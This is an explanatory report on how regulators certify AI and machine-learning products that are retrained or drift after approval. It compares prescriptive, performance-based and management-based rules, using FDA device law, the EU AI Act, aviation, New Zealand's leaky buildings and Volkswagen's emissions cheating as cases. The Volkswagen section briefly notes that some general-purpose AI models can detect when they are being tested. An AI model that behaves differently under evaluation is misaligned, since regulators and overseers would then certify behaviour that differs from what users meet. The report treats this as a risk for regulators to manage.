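# Performance-based and prescriptive regulation of systems that learn after certification

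## Three kinds of rule and the ways software changes after approval

Governments control many dangerous products through certification, a formal finding that a product meets the rules. The regulator, a body it has appointed, or the manufacturer itself may make this finding. The finding rests on tests and documents that describe the product as it was when tested. That is usually good enough for a hip implant or a brake pad, because later copies closely resemble the first and, apart from wear, stay that way.

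Software that learns from data can change after certification, so the software in use may differ from what was tested. A hospital might buy a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans because version 1 is certified. Two years later, it might be running version 6 on images from a new scanner, with older patients than those in the original tests, which covered only version 1.

Medical regulation in the United States shows the mismatch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Troy Tazbaz, who headed the FDA's digital health centre, put it more bluntly at a 2024 industry conference, saying the rules dated from 1976 and were written for "a very, very different type of product",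 according to Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?* Automated vehicles and the software that helps run electric grids raise the same problem under different laws.

### Fixing the means, the result or the process

A regulator could use any of three kinds of rule to prevent scalds from the bath taps in a care home, a hazard that involves no software. A prescriptive rule specifies the design, component or procedure a firm must use, such as a mixing valve of a particular design on every bath. A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the means to the firm. The regulator could set a maximum temperature for the water that comes out of the tap and let the home decide how to meet it. A management-based rule requires a firm to plan, document and run its own process for controlling a risk. The home would have to write a scald-prevention plan, measure the water temperature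 on a schedule, train its staff and keep records of what went wrong.

Suppose the home installs a more powerful boiler, a change much like retraining a model. Under the valve rule, the home still complies because the valve is still there, even if it can't cope with the hotter supply. Under the temperature rule, the same limit applies, but last year's thermometer reading no longer shows that the home meets it, so someone has to take a new one. Under the management rule, the result depends on whether the plan covers new boilers and whether anyone follows it.

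Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, applies the same three categories to machine learning in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Coglianese rules out prescription because a regulator would have to tell firms exactly how to design, train and use their algorithms, and no regulator knows enough to do that. Performance rules look better, but they need an outcome that the regulator can define precisely and monitor. "Fair" and "explainable" are much less precise than that, and even with "safe", the regulator must still decide how safe is safe enough. Coglianese therefore leans towards management-based rules, while warning that firms can let them become mere paperwork.

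The argument against performance rules rests on how varied machine learning is, so it weakens as the product gets narrower. A regulator writing one rule for shopping recommendations, cancer detection and autopilots will struggle to name a common result, but one dealing only with software that finds bleeding in brain scans can ask what share of bleeds it finds. Coglianese allows for something like this, saying that performance rules may work where the algorithm sits inside a larger system that outsiders can observe and test. Which kind of rule reduces harm is a separate, empirical question.

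Regulators often combine these kinds of rule. The FDA requires every device maker it regulates to follow its quality management regulation, which is a management-based rule, and it also requires most makers of AI devices to submit evidence of how the particular device performs.

### Locked models and adaptive systems

A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. An adaptive system changes its behaviour after certification through learning, either continuously or by periodic retraining. Official documents use the word "adaptive" in different ways. In the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the standard example of an adaptive algorithm is one that learns continuously. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and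 colleagues at the FDA, uses the word only for models that developers retrain in distinct versions, which it places between locked models and continuous learners.

Under the broader definition, a product can be locked on any given day and adaptive over its lifetime. The 2019 paper divides adaptation into two stages. In the first, the algorithm learns, for instance from new cases that the developer has added to the training database. In the second, the update, the new version goes into use. Only the update affects patients, so somebody can test the new version first if there is a pause between the stages.

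In practice, most AI products in regulated use are locked between releases, so "learning after certification" usually means that the developer retrains the model and ships a new version. The evidence for this is strongest in medicine. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, an article on AI in gynaecological cancer, describes most deployed medical AI as effectively locked. Regulators have contributed to this. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* finds that the Chinese and Japanese authorities both tend to approve locked versions. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reports that China explicitly prohibits devices from continuing to learn once they are in use.

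European law has much the same effect by omission. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, the European Union's device regulation has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring algorithms that teach themselves after deployment, which may lead manufacturers to freeze their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that a reform now under discussion would not change this. The reform would let manufacturers plan for changes they can foresee, which excludes open-ended learning.

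Fierce Biotech reported in 2024 that the FDA had not authorised any device that updates itself, although it had authorised about 950 AI devices. By June 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the total at roughly 1,450. No self-updating device seems to be among the additions, but the public record is an unreliable way to check. Vokinger, Hwang and Kesselheim (2022), in *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, found that the FDA's published summaries did not reveal whether a cleared device was locked or adaptive. For example, the manufacturer's website described Illumeo, an image-management system, as "adaptive", but the FDA's summary did not mention this.

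McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it describes as the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign of any authorised device built on generative AI. A language model doesn't learn from its conversations unless somebody retrains it, so clearing one doesn't amount to clearing software that learns in use. But most such models don't fit the definition of "locked" neatly either, because they generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently twice with no change to the software.

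### How a certificate goes out of date

Continuous learning in use is the extreme case. The device adjusts itself as it takes in new cases, so the version the regulator examined may be replaced soon after the device enters use. Vokinger and colleagues worry that small changes, each of which the manufacturer anticipated, can add up to an unanticipated divergence from the approved version. They suggest, among other things, that an authorisation should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps five years, so that the regulator has to review the cumulative change.

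Periodic retraining is slower and leaves clear points at which to test. A developer may retrain because performance has dropped, because the inputs are about to change, or because a lot of new data has accumulated. The original certificate then describes an earlier version of the product on sale, and the new version's score can also mislead. Burgon and colleagues give a toy example in which a model scores 0.6 before retraining and 0.8 after it, with each version tested on data from its own time. The same two scores could arise because the model has improved, or because the new test set is easier and the model has learned nothing. A new version can also do better on this year's patients and worse on last year's, which matters if patients like last year's still arrive.

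How a new version is released is separate from how often the model learns. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) distinguishes changes that software makes automatically from changes that need some human input, review or decision, and allows for a mixture. It treats "continuous learning" as another name for the automatic kind. But a system that retrains only once a month could also install each new version without human review. A person who signs off each release can at least check whether the certificate still fits, while automatic release relies on whatever checks the designers built in beforehand.

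Changes also differ in how many copies of the product they affect. A global change goes to every copy, while a local change adapts one copy to its surroundings. The FDA's 2019 paper gives examples of local changes, such as tuning a device to a hospital's own patients or to a particular physician's preferences. A global update makes the certificate out of date for every copy, but there is still only one product to re-examine. After local adaptation, a single certificate covers many products that behave differently. Tazbaz described the difficulty of deciding what a regulator should do with a model that runs in 20 separate hospital systems if one has an adverse event and the other 19 are fine.

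A system can learn at many sites and still change in the same way at all of them. FDA's glossary of digital health terms describes federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on data that never leave the building and sends only the resulting model updates to a central server. The server combines them into one improved model for everyone.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), manufacturers that want the FDA to approve future changes in advance should specify whether the changes are automatic or manual, whether they are global or local, and how often they may happen. The FDA reissued its guidance on these advance approvals in August 2025.

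A certificate can also become outdated when the software has not changed. Drift is a change in a system's performance caused by changes in its inputs, users or surroundings. Marc Lamoureux, a manager at Canada's health regulator, told the same 2024 conference that "performance today isn't necessarily a promise of performance tomorrow". The FDA's glossary defines the narrower term "data drift" as a shift in the inputs that reach a deployed model, and attributes it to differences between medical practices and to changes over time in patients, diseases and data collection methods.

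Burgon and colleagues isolate the effect of changing data by taking the old version's score on the old data and subtracting the same version's score on the new data. Since the model is the same in both tests, any loss comes from the data. They tried this on X-ray images, in a simulation where one patient population gradually replaced another, and the loss was greatest at the step where the second population first appeared. Retraining recovered most of the loss when the whole model could change. When the researchers froze everything except the last layer, performance declined over four rounds of retraining, even though the model still performed well on the older images. Because the shifts were simulated, the results tell us little about how fast drift happens in a real clinic, but they do show that locking a model doesn't protect it from drift and that a retrained model can also fail to keep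 up.

The way people use a program can also drift. Clinicians who have worked with a reliable program for a year may stop checking it. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, warns that testing and early use may not reveal this over-reliance. The draft also describes a case that falls between drift and an update. A device may contain another company's general-purpose model, and the device's performance may fall when that company changes the model, even though the device maker has released no update.

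### Four forms of control

Regulators have four main ways to regulate a product or the people who run it, and each applies to these changes at a different point.

Premarket authorisation is the usual form of rule for medical devices. A regulator or an appointed body reviews the device before anyone may sell it. In the United States, a high-risk device needs premarket approval, generally with at least one prospective trial. Most AI devices count as moderate-risk and take a lighter route, the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. Low- and moderate-risk devices with no such equivalent can use a separate route, De Novo. Successive claims of equivalence can link a new device to much older ones. Vokinger and colleagues trace one AI product for liver and lung cancer, cleared in 2018, through heart-imaging software from 1998 to devices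 on sale before 1976. In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies review devices in all but the lowest-risk class. Significant changes after authorisation generally require another submission.

Europe and many other places use type approval for cars. An authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells cars built to it, and the manufacturer must then keep production in line with that design. Because the approval covers the design, a software update may mean that cars already on the road no longer match the approved design.

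Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the standards, without prior approval from an authority. The United States regulates new cars this way, and the European Union does the same for its lowest-risk medical devices. Governments act mainly afterwards, by testing products on the market and forcing recalls, so a bad update may reach the public before any official has seen it.

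The last form puts continuing duties on an operator. An electric grid company, for example, has to keep the system within set limits every day, whatever forecasting or control software it uses. The duty still applies when the software changes, and no product certificate has to be updated for each new version. The weakness is that a breach of the limits may be the first sign of a bad update.

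## Choosing whether to regulate the design, the result or the management process

The standard theory of when to use each kind of rule developed from the regulation of meat plants, chemical works and factories, well before retrained software became a concern. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that each one targets. Management-based rules target the planning stage, prescriptive rules (which they call technology-based) target the acting stage, and performance-based rules target the output stage.

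The choice between regulating the design, the result or the management process depends on what the government can find out most cheaply, because research and inspection are expensive. If they cost nothing, any of the three would work. The government could write an endlessly detailed prescription, put an exact price on every harm, or check every management plan in full.

Prescription is workable when firms are alike, by which Coglianese and Lazer mean that most firms operate in similar ways at any one time and their technology stays much the same over the years. A performance rule is workable when the government can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. If both conditions hold, the regulator can use either kind of rule. If neither holds, a management-based rule is the main option left, but it works only if the regulator can tell a good plan from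 a bad one and can see whether the firm follows it.

Arguments about which of these to regulate rest mostly on reasoning, with little testing. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, summarise a workshop of American officials and researchers, several of whom thought performance rules were better than design rules in the vast majority of situations. The three then searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world for systematic studies comparing performance rules with the alternatives, but found none.

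### Are the products alike, and do they stay alike?

Prescriptive regulation needs a system to stay the same, because a prescriptive rule assumes that somebody has worked out which design gives safe results. Retraining changes the system they studied, and local adaptation makes copies of it differ from one another.

In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese argues against prescriptive rules for machine learning partly because its uses vary so widely. The methods vary almost as much, and one company may use the same model for different purposes, as Meta does when it classifies images both to flag harmful content and to recommend posts. An "algorithm" is often several algorithms working together, and developers keep replacing them. The possible harms also vary, from injury to discrimination to loss of privacy.

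The argument against prescribing the design is convincing for the model itself. If a regulator fixed the type of neural network and the number of training images for software that finds bleeding in brain scans, the rule would soon be out of date, and nobody could say how much it had improved safety.

But a regulated product includes more than its model. Coglianese and Lazer note in a footnote that regulatory problems often have several components, and that a regulator can apply the theory to each one separately. Some components of a learning product hardly vary. The obvious candidates are version records, logging and rollback (going back to an earlier version), though a regulator can prescribe some of these more fully than others.

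Version records are the easiest requirement to meet and to check. Any firm that updates its product in releases can give each release a unique number and keep a copy of it, whether the product reads scans or steers a car. An inspector can check the records quickly without understanding the model.

Logging requirements are nearly as general. A rule could require the firm to store every output with the time and the version that produced it. The rule could less easily set in advance how much of the input to keep, because hospitals have to protect patients' privacy and a car's cameras record far more than firms would want to store.

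A regulator can require a firm to keep the previous version of a system ready and to rehearse rolling back to it, but can't sensibly prescribe when to roll back, because drift may have left the old version worse than the new one. A system that learns continuously may have no earlier version unless the firm saves copies, so the rule would also have to require it to save them.

Record-keeping rules are consistent with Coglianese's argument because they leave the design and training of the algorithm to the firm. They make other rules enforceable, since without records an investigator may be unable to establish which version was running when a patient was harmed. A firm can still keep perfect logs of a model that misses half the bleeds, so record-keeping rules don't make a system safe by themselves.

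Record-keeping was part of management-based regulation in the food and chemical programmes that Coglianese and Lazer studied, but whether a particular record-keeping rule belongs in that category depends on its wording. "Keep adequate records" lets the firm decide what to record, while "store the version number with every output" specifies what to record.

Prescription is generally practical because inspectors can work from a checklist and firms know what they have to do. Small firms in particular may prefer instructions to the cost of working out how to reach a target, according to Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead. They add that design rules may be the better choice when a failure would be very serious and existing technology is known to work well. Some parts of a nuclear plant fit those conditions better than most machine learning does.

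A prescribed design may not work, and the rule can hide this. Some of the workshop's participants called prescription a "fig leaf" because nobody may know, or have even examined, how well the required design performs. Prescription also gives firms little reason to look for a better design. Regulators often respond with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use a different design if it can show that its own performs as well. The clause is a good solution when someone can measure that performance, but it doesn't help much otherwise, because the regulator then faces the same measurement problem that makes performance rules difficult.

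### Can anyone measure the result before harm occurs?

A performance rule lets firms use new methods and look for the cheapest way to comply, and the regulator doesn't have to rewrite the rule whenever the technology changes. This suits learning software, but as with the care home's new boiler, performance must be measured again after each change. Because of drift, even an unchanged version needs to be measured again from time to time.

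Timing matters as much as cost. Laboratories can detect bacteria in meat, but Coglianese and Lazer note that some meat has to leave the plant before the results come back. A developer of scan-reading software can test each version before release on images for which doctors already know the diagnosis. But if the goal is for patients to live longer, the evidence could take years, and the developer may have replaced the version several times by then. The regulator will probably settle for a proxy, such as the share of bleeds found, and will need to check periodically that it still tracks survival.

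Regulators who specify the result must also decide how tightly to define it. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give the example of plants growing beside a railway. A loose standard requires that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, while a tight one requires them to be at least three feet from the track. The tight standard is far easier to enforce, but it may allow a tall tree four feet away that blocks the view.

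Rare disasters are the hardest case because there are too few to measure performance by counting them, so firms have to predict it from simulations. One workshop participant feared "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own models too favorably to its design. Predictions also go out of date. Fire engineers may predict that a building's sprinklers will cope, but that prediction may no longer hold if the owner changes the building's use. Retraining can make predictions about software outdated in the same way, and more often. This is part of the appeal of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for self-driving vehicles. Grid regulators have an easier task because they can measure much of an operator's performance continuously.

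#### New Zealand's leaking buildings

One of the best-known failures of performance-based regulation happened in New Zealand, which replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to encourage innovation and efficiency. As May (2004) describes in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, the law set broad objectives, builders chose how to meet them, and either the local council or a private certifier confirmed that they had. The law did not specify any inspections during construction.

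Builders adopted a Mediterranean style with flat roofs, small eaves and seamless cladding. Mosley (2025) recounts in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* that from 1995 a revised timber standard also let them use untreated pine for the frames. Water got in behind the cladding, could not drain out, and rotted the wood.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites estimates of 22,000 to 89,000 affected homes and a liability of $11.3 billion in 2008 New Zealand dollars. Mosley reports that other experts have put the cost at $23 billion. Damage is still coming to light. In 2024 a complex of 61 Auckland townhouses, built around 2000, turned out to have decaying frames, and the price of a unit fell from $850,000 to about $420,000. Mosley multiplies that drop by the 61 units to get a rough total loss of $26.2 million. The law bars claims after ten years, so the owners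 can't sue over the original work.

May thinks the leaks would have happened even under the old prescriptive code. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver suspended its use until Canada had updated its code, but New Zealand took longer to address the problem. Councils and certifiers there couldn't judge the new cladding, and developers could choose whichever of them was more lenient. An official inquiry also found that the code had no performance objective for providing shelter and contained little about keeping out moisture, so there was barely a performance standard for leaks to enforce. May calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation.

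Zuccollo and Hensen doubt that the reform was a net loss. They rely on Layton, who roughly estimated the net cost at about $1.4 billion in 1991 present value and calculated that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have covered it. This doesn't show that the building industry achieved that gain, and the gain would have done little for the people whose houses rotted.

Their account of the cause is more useful to anyone approving software updates. The decisions to adopt the new style and to use untreated timber were made at different times for different reasons. Each removed a defence against damp, and people approved both based on how they expected them to perform, with little evidence. Vokinger and colleagues have the same worry about small updates to medical software.

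New Zealand replaced its law in 2004 with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (Mumford, 2010) describes as "still performance-based but more conservative".

#### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Unlike New Zealand's regulators, who hardly measured the result, American regulators tested the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory against a numerical limit, and the cars passed. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, explain that the company had programmed its engines to meet the standard during the test and then switch to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level. The deception went undetected for nearly seven years and cost the company $14.7 billion.

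The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a very similar case in the 1990s. Its test for heavy truck engines measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make them more responsive, which increased emissions. Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million, then the largest sum the EPA had collected in an enforcement case.

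Volkswagen cheated on purpose, but learning software can become fitted to a test without anyone intending it. A developer that retrains many times, checks each version on the same test images and releases the best scorer will tend to pick one that does better on those images than on new ones. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* lists "teaching to the test" among the dangers of performance rules generally. Some general-purpose AI models can detect when they are being tested.

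Coglianese and Nash want regulators to work out in advance how firms might respond to a test, and then to keep looking for signs of evasion, rather than give up on performance rules. A 40-fold gap is easy to see once somebody measures cars on ordinary roads. The equivalent for software is to test it on data the developer has never seen and compare the score with results in ordinary use. These checks make a performance rule more expensive than it first appears, because they have to be repeated for every version.

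### Can the regulator judge the firm's process?

Where products vary and nobody can measure the result in time, the regulator has to rely on the firm's planning. Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show when firms will plan honestly. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *E(M)* the payoff the firm expects from carrying out the measures it identifies by planning. Without penalties, the firm plans only if *E(M)* is greater than *C*.

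Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise it reveals nothing of value. *E(M)* is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a problem that only the public cares about, which the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million. *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

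A developer of medical software has to decide whether to check a retrained model on, say, very old patients. If the rule only requires firms to fix the problems they find, it discourages them from looking. The regulator therefore has to require firms to look for problems as well as fix them, and it needs enough data and expertise to judge whether they looked properly.

The early record of US food regulation is not encouraging on that point. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), food companies identify the steps at which contamination could occur, set limits for each step and monitor them. The FDA inspected fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line inspectors had chosen wasn't running, so they reviewed paperwork instead. Three years into the programme, most processors' plans still broke the HACCP rule.

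The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. Coglianese and Lazer noted that a firm that changed its process would either have to wait years for a review or go ahead with a plan nobody had checked.

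Learning makes this worse. If a developer changes its training process every few months and the regulator needs years to review each change, the regulator will always be studying a process that the developer no longer uses. An inspector who arrives between training runs, much like one who visits a fish plant when the line is idle, has only the firm's records to go on. Software can, however, record its own operation automatically and in more detail than a fish plant can. This is another reason to prescribe the logs, although somebody still has to check that they are genuine.

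The evidence from factories is more encouraging. Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. These rules required plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but did not prescribe methods or results. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those under such rules with the rest. Plants under the rules made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and also finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic pollution.

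Bennear's study is the best evidence of the three cases because it has a large sample and a comparison group. But states chose whether to adopt the rules, so something else about those states might explain part of the difference. The study also compares plants with and without a planning duty, so it doesn't test whether a planning duty works better than a strict limit on releases.

Massachusetts required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out, yet in one survey about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning helped because using fewer toxic chemicals often saves money, so once a plant had looked for ways to cut its use, it had its own reasons to act.

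Developers of learning software only sometimes have that kind of motive. If a model gets worse for everyone, customers will complain and the developer will want to fix it. If it gets worse only for a small group of patients whose results no hospital counts separately, the developer may lose nothing by leaving it alone. A duty to plan might be enough for the general decline, but for the small group the regulator would also need to enforce a duty to act. Even good management may not last. Coglianese accepts in an essay in The Regulatory Review that the evidence on long-term effects is less clear.

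The regulator must also decide how much detail to put into a management rule. A rule that asks only for "appropriate" procedures gives inspectors no consistent way to decide that a firm has failed, while one that spells out every step becomes prescriptive and takes away firms' freedom to adapt. One option is to approve each plan before the firm uses it, as Canada did for fish processors. The United States did not, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to a lack of money. They think early approval is most useful when it is hard to say in advance what a good plan looks like, which is often true of machine learning.

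### Matching the rule to the conditions

Many regulators combine these approaches. American meat plants had to write hazard plans and also meet a limit on *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning. American passenger trains must have parts in each carriage that absorb the force of a crash, and must also absorb a set amount of that force. For software that finds bleeding in brain scans, a sensible combination would prescribe version records and logs, set a minimum share of bleeds that every release must find, and require the developer to search for patient groups on whom the software does worse.

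None of the three kinds of rule will do much good if products vary, nobody can measure the result, and the regulator can't judge the process. The regulator can hire experts or rely on outside auditors, although auditors have some incentive to go easy on the firms that pay them. It can also approve the product only for a narrow use in which someone can measure the result, or only in locked versions.

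| Are the products alike and stable? | Can anyone measure the result before harm occurs? | Can the regulator judge the firm's process? | Suitable rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not essential | Prescriptive | Version numbers and logs in a fixed format |
| Yes | Yes | Not essential | Performance-based, or prescriptive with an equivalency clause | A temperature limit or a mixing valve for care-home taps |
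| No | Yes, for every version | Not essential | Performance-based, with a fresh test for each release and checks in ordinary use | A minimum share of bleeds found in brain scans |
| No | Only in part, or too late for some products | Yes | Management-based, with a limit on the results that someone can measure | Hazard plans and *Salmonella* limits in meat plants |
| No | No | Yes | Management-based, with duties to plan and to carry out the plan | Prevention of rare chemical accidents |
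| No | No | No | None until the regulator gains expertise or narrows the approval | A continuously learning product with no agreed measure of safety |

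## Deciding which changes need a new approval

Under either kind of rule, a regulator has to decide which changes need a new approval. If every change does, officials spend their time on font sizes and security patches, and developers put off improvements to avoid the paperwork, but if hardly any do, the certificate soon stops matching the product in use. American device law bases this decision on what a change could do to patients, while under the European Union's AI Act it depends heavily on whether somebody assessed the change in advance. Aviation regulators have so far avoided much of the problem by approving only models that stop learning before they enter service. Later sections cover the separate triggers in the rules for vehicles and general-purpose models.

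### The American test: what could the change do?

A US manufacturer needs a new 510(k) clearance before it sells a device with a major change in intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Manufacturers and officials have often disagreed about what "significantly" means. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out the agency's interpretation. It isn't binding and doesn't cover high-risk devices with premarket approval, but it does apply to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices take.

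If the manufacturer's risk assessment concludes that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer has to submit it even if the new version then passes every test. An unexpected test result, however, reopens a decision not to submit. A manufacturer will probably also need a new clearance for a change intended to make patients' outcomes significantly better. This is awkward for learning software, since improvement is the usual reason for retraining.

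The manufacturer decides by working through a flowchart. A change usually needs no submission if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared. For any other change, the manufacturer considers whether it creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, whether it alters a safeguard against such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. If it does any of these, it probably needs a new 510(k). The FDA advises manufacturers to judge a software risk by its severity alone if they can't estimate its probability, because software failures tend to be systematic rather than random.

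The worked examples are more helpful than the flowchart. If a laboratory analyser gets 20% faster because its maker has shortened a chemical reaction, the maker should submit the change, since the shorter reaction might give wrong results. If it gets 5% faster because samples travel to the needle more quickly, a note in the maker's files is probably enough.

Another pair of examples concerns a surgical robot that halts when its position sensors disagree. To reduce false alarms, the manufacturer lets the tip of the instrument move slightly further before the robot stops. The manufacturer finds the wider limit safe in its own analysis, but the change still needs a new clearance because it loosens a safeguard that the FDA cleared at a stricter setting. If the manufacturer instead reduces false alarms by calculating the movement more accurately and keeps the old limit, it has no reason to submit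 under the safeguard question.

The manufacturer decides whether a change needs a new 510(k). If it decides not to submit one, it documents the change and its reasons, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the file. The agency has since replaced the quality rules that the guidance cites, according to a note on FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance for other kinds of change. The test for a new 510(k) comes from a separate regulation.

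### The European test: did anyone foresee the change?

The AI Act calls a change that needs a new approval a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change to a high-risk system already on the market or in use must meet two conditions to count as one. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, the EU's name for the check that leads to certification. Second, the change either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed.

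Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Under the same article, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and described them in the technical documentation. A locked model that its developer retrains in the laboratory may not "continue to learn" in this sense. That probably makes little difference, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment.

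The exemption moves much of the scrutiny to the first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define its scope, since a broad scope spares them later reassessments. An assessor who accepts "periodic retraining on new data" without limits on performance has approved almost any change in advance. According to Schnurr, changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, so how well the exemption works depends on those limits.

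It is still unclear which unplanned changes need a new approval. Schnurr imagines a retailer whose software ranks job applicants. The retailer might retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings screen, which would change the system's risks but not its code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Schnurr treats all three changes as grey areas, and the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

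Schnurr would like those guidelines to exclude routine updates from the definition, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. Apple and Microsoft, which are among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, would benefit from that exclusion. The argument is reasonable for many updates, but "routine" describes how often a provider retrains its model, and a monthly retraining can still change which errors the model makes.

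The definition can also apply to customers. A hospital that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and is then responsible for having it assessed.

#### When the Act applies, and how it fits with device law

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. It did not change the wording of Articles 3(23) and 43(4).

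The legislators also rejected a proposal to regulate medical devices mostly under their own sector's law. As a result, the AI Act will apply to these devices alongside device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, notes that an AI device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it.

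Until August 2028, the manufacturer of such a device needs to consider only device law. Under that law, according to *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* by von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn, notified bodies certify AI in a fixed state and review a retrained system again whenever its maker has substantially changed it. After August 2028, the manufacturer will have to apply both tests to each update, although one notified body can check both sets of requirements in a single assessment.

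The overlap between the AI Act and device law may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and in those areas it can limit the Act's Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles don't include the definition of substantial modification, but a change can't affect compliance with a requirement that no longer applies. The Commission could therefore narrow the range of changes that need a new approval without amending the definition.

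The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on sale before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is unclear whether retraining alone counts as a significant change in design, so a manufacturer with a scan reader on sale in July 2028 may stop updating it to keep it outside the Act.

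### Aviation: only models that have finished learning

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA's first approvals will go to learned models. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know the process from the applicant's side.

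Collins provided an early trial case, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company and the FAA chose it because the risk was low, since the pilot can ignore the advice and the function ranks near the bottom of aviation's criticality scale. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which it uses to settle novel questions case by case.

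The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began from a similar position and specified more of it in advance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its early policy accepted only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which people label the training examples with the right answers. The policy also excluded the two most critical classes of component.

In November 2025 EASA published a wider proposal, which it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. In unsupervised learning, a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. The term doesn't specify when the training happens, so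 covering unsupervised learning doesn't amount to letting a model learn in flight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

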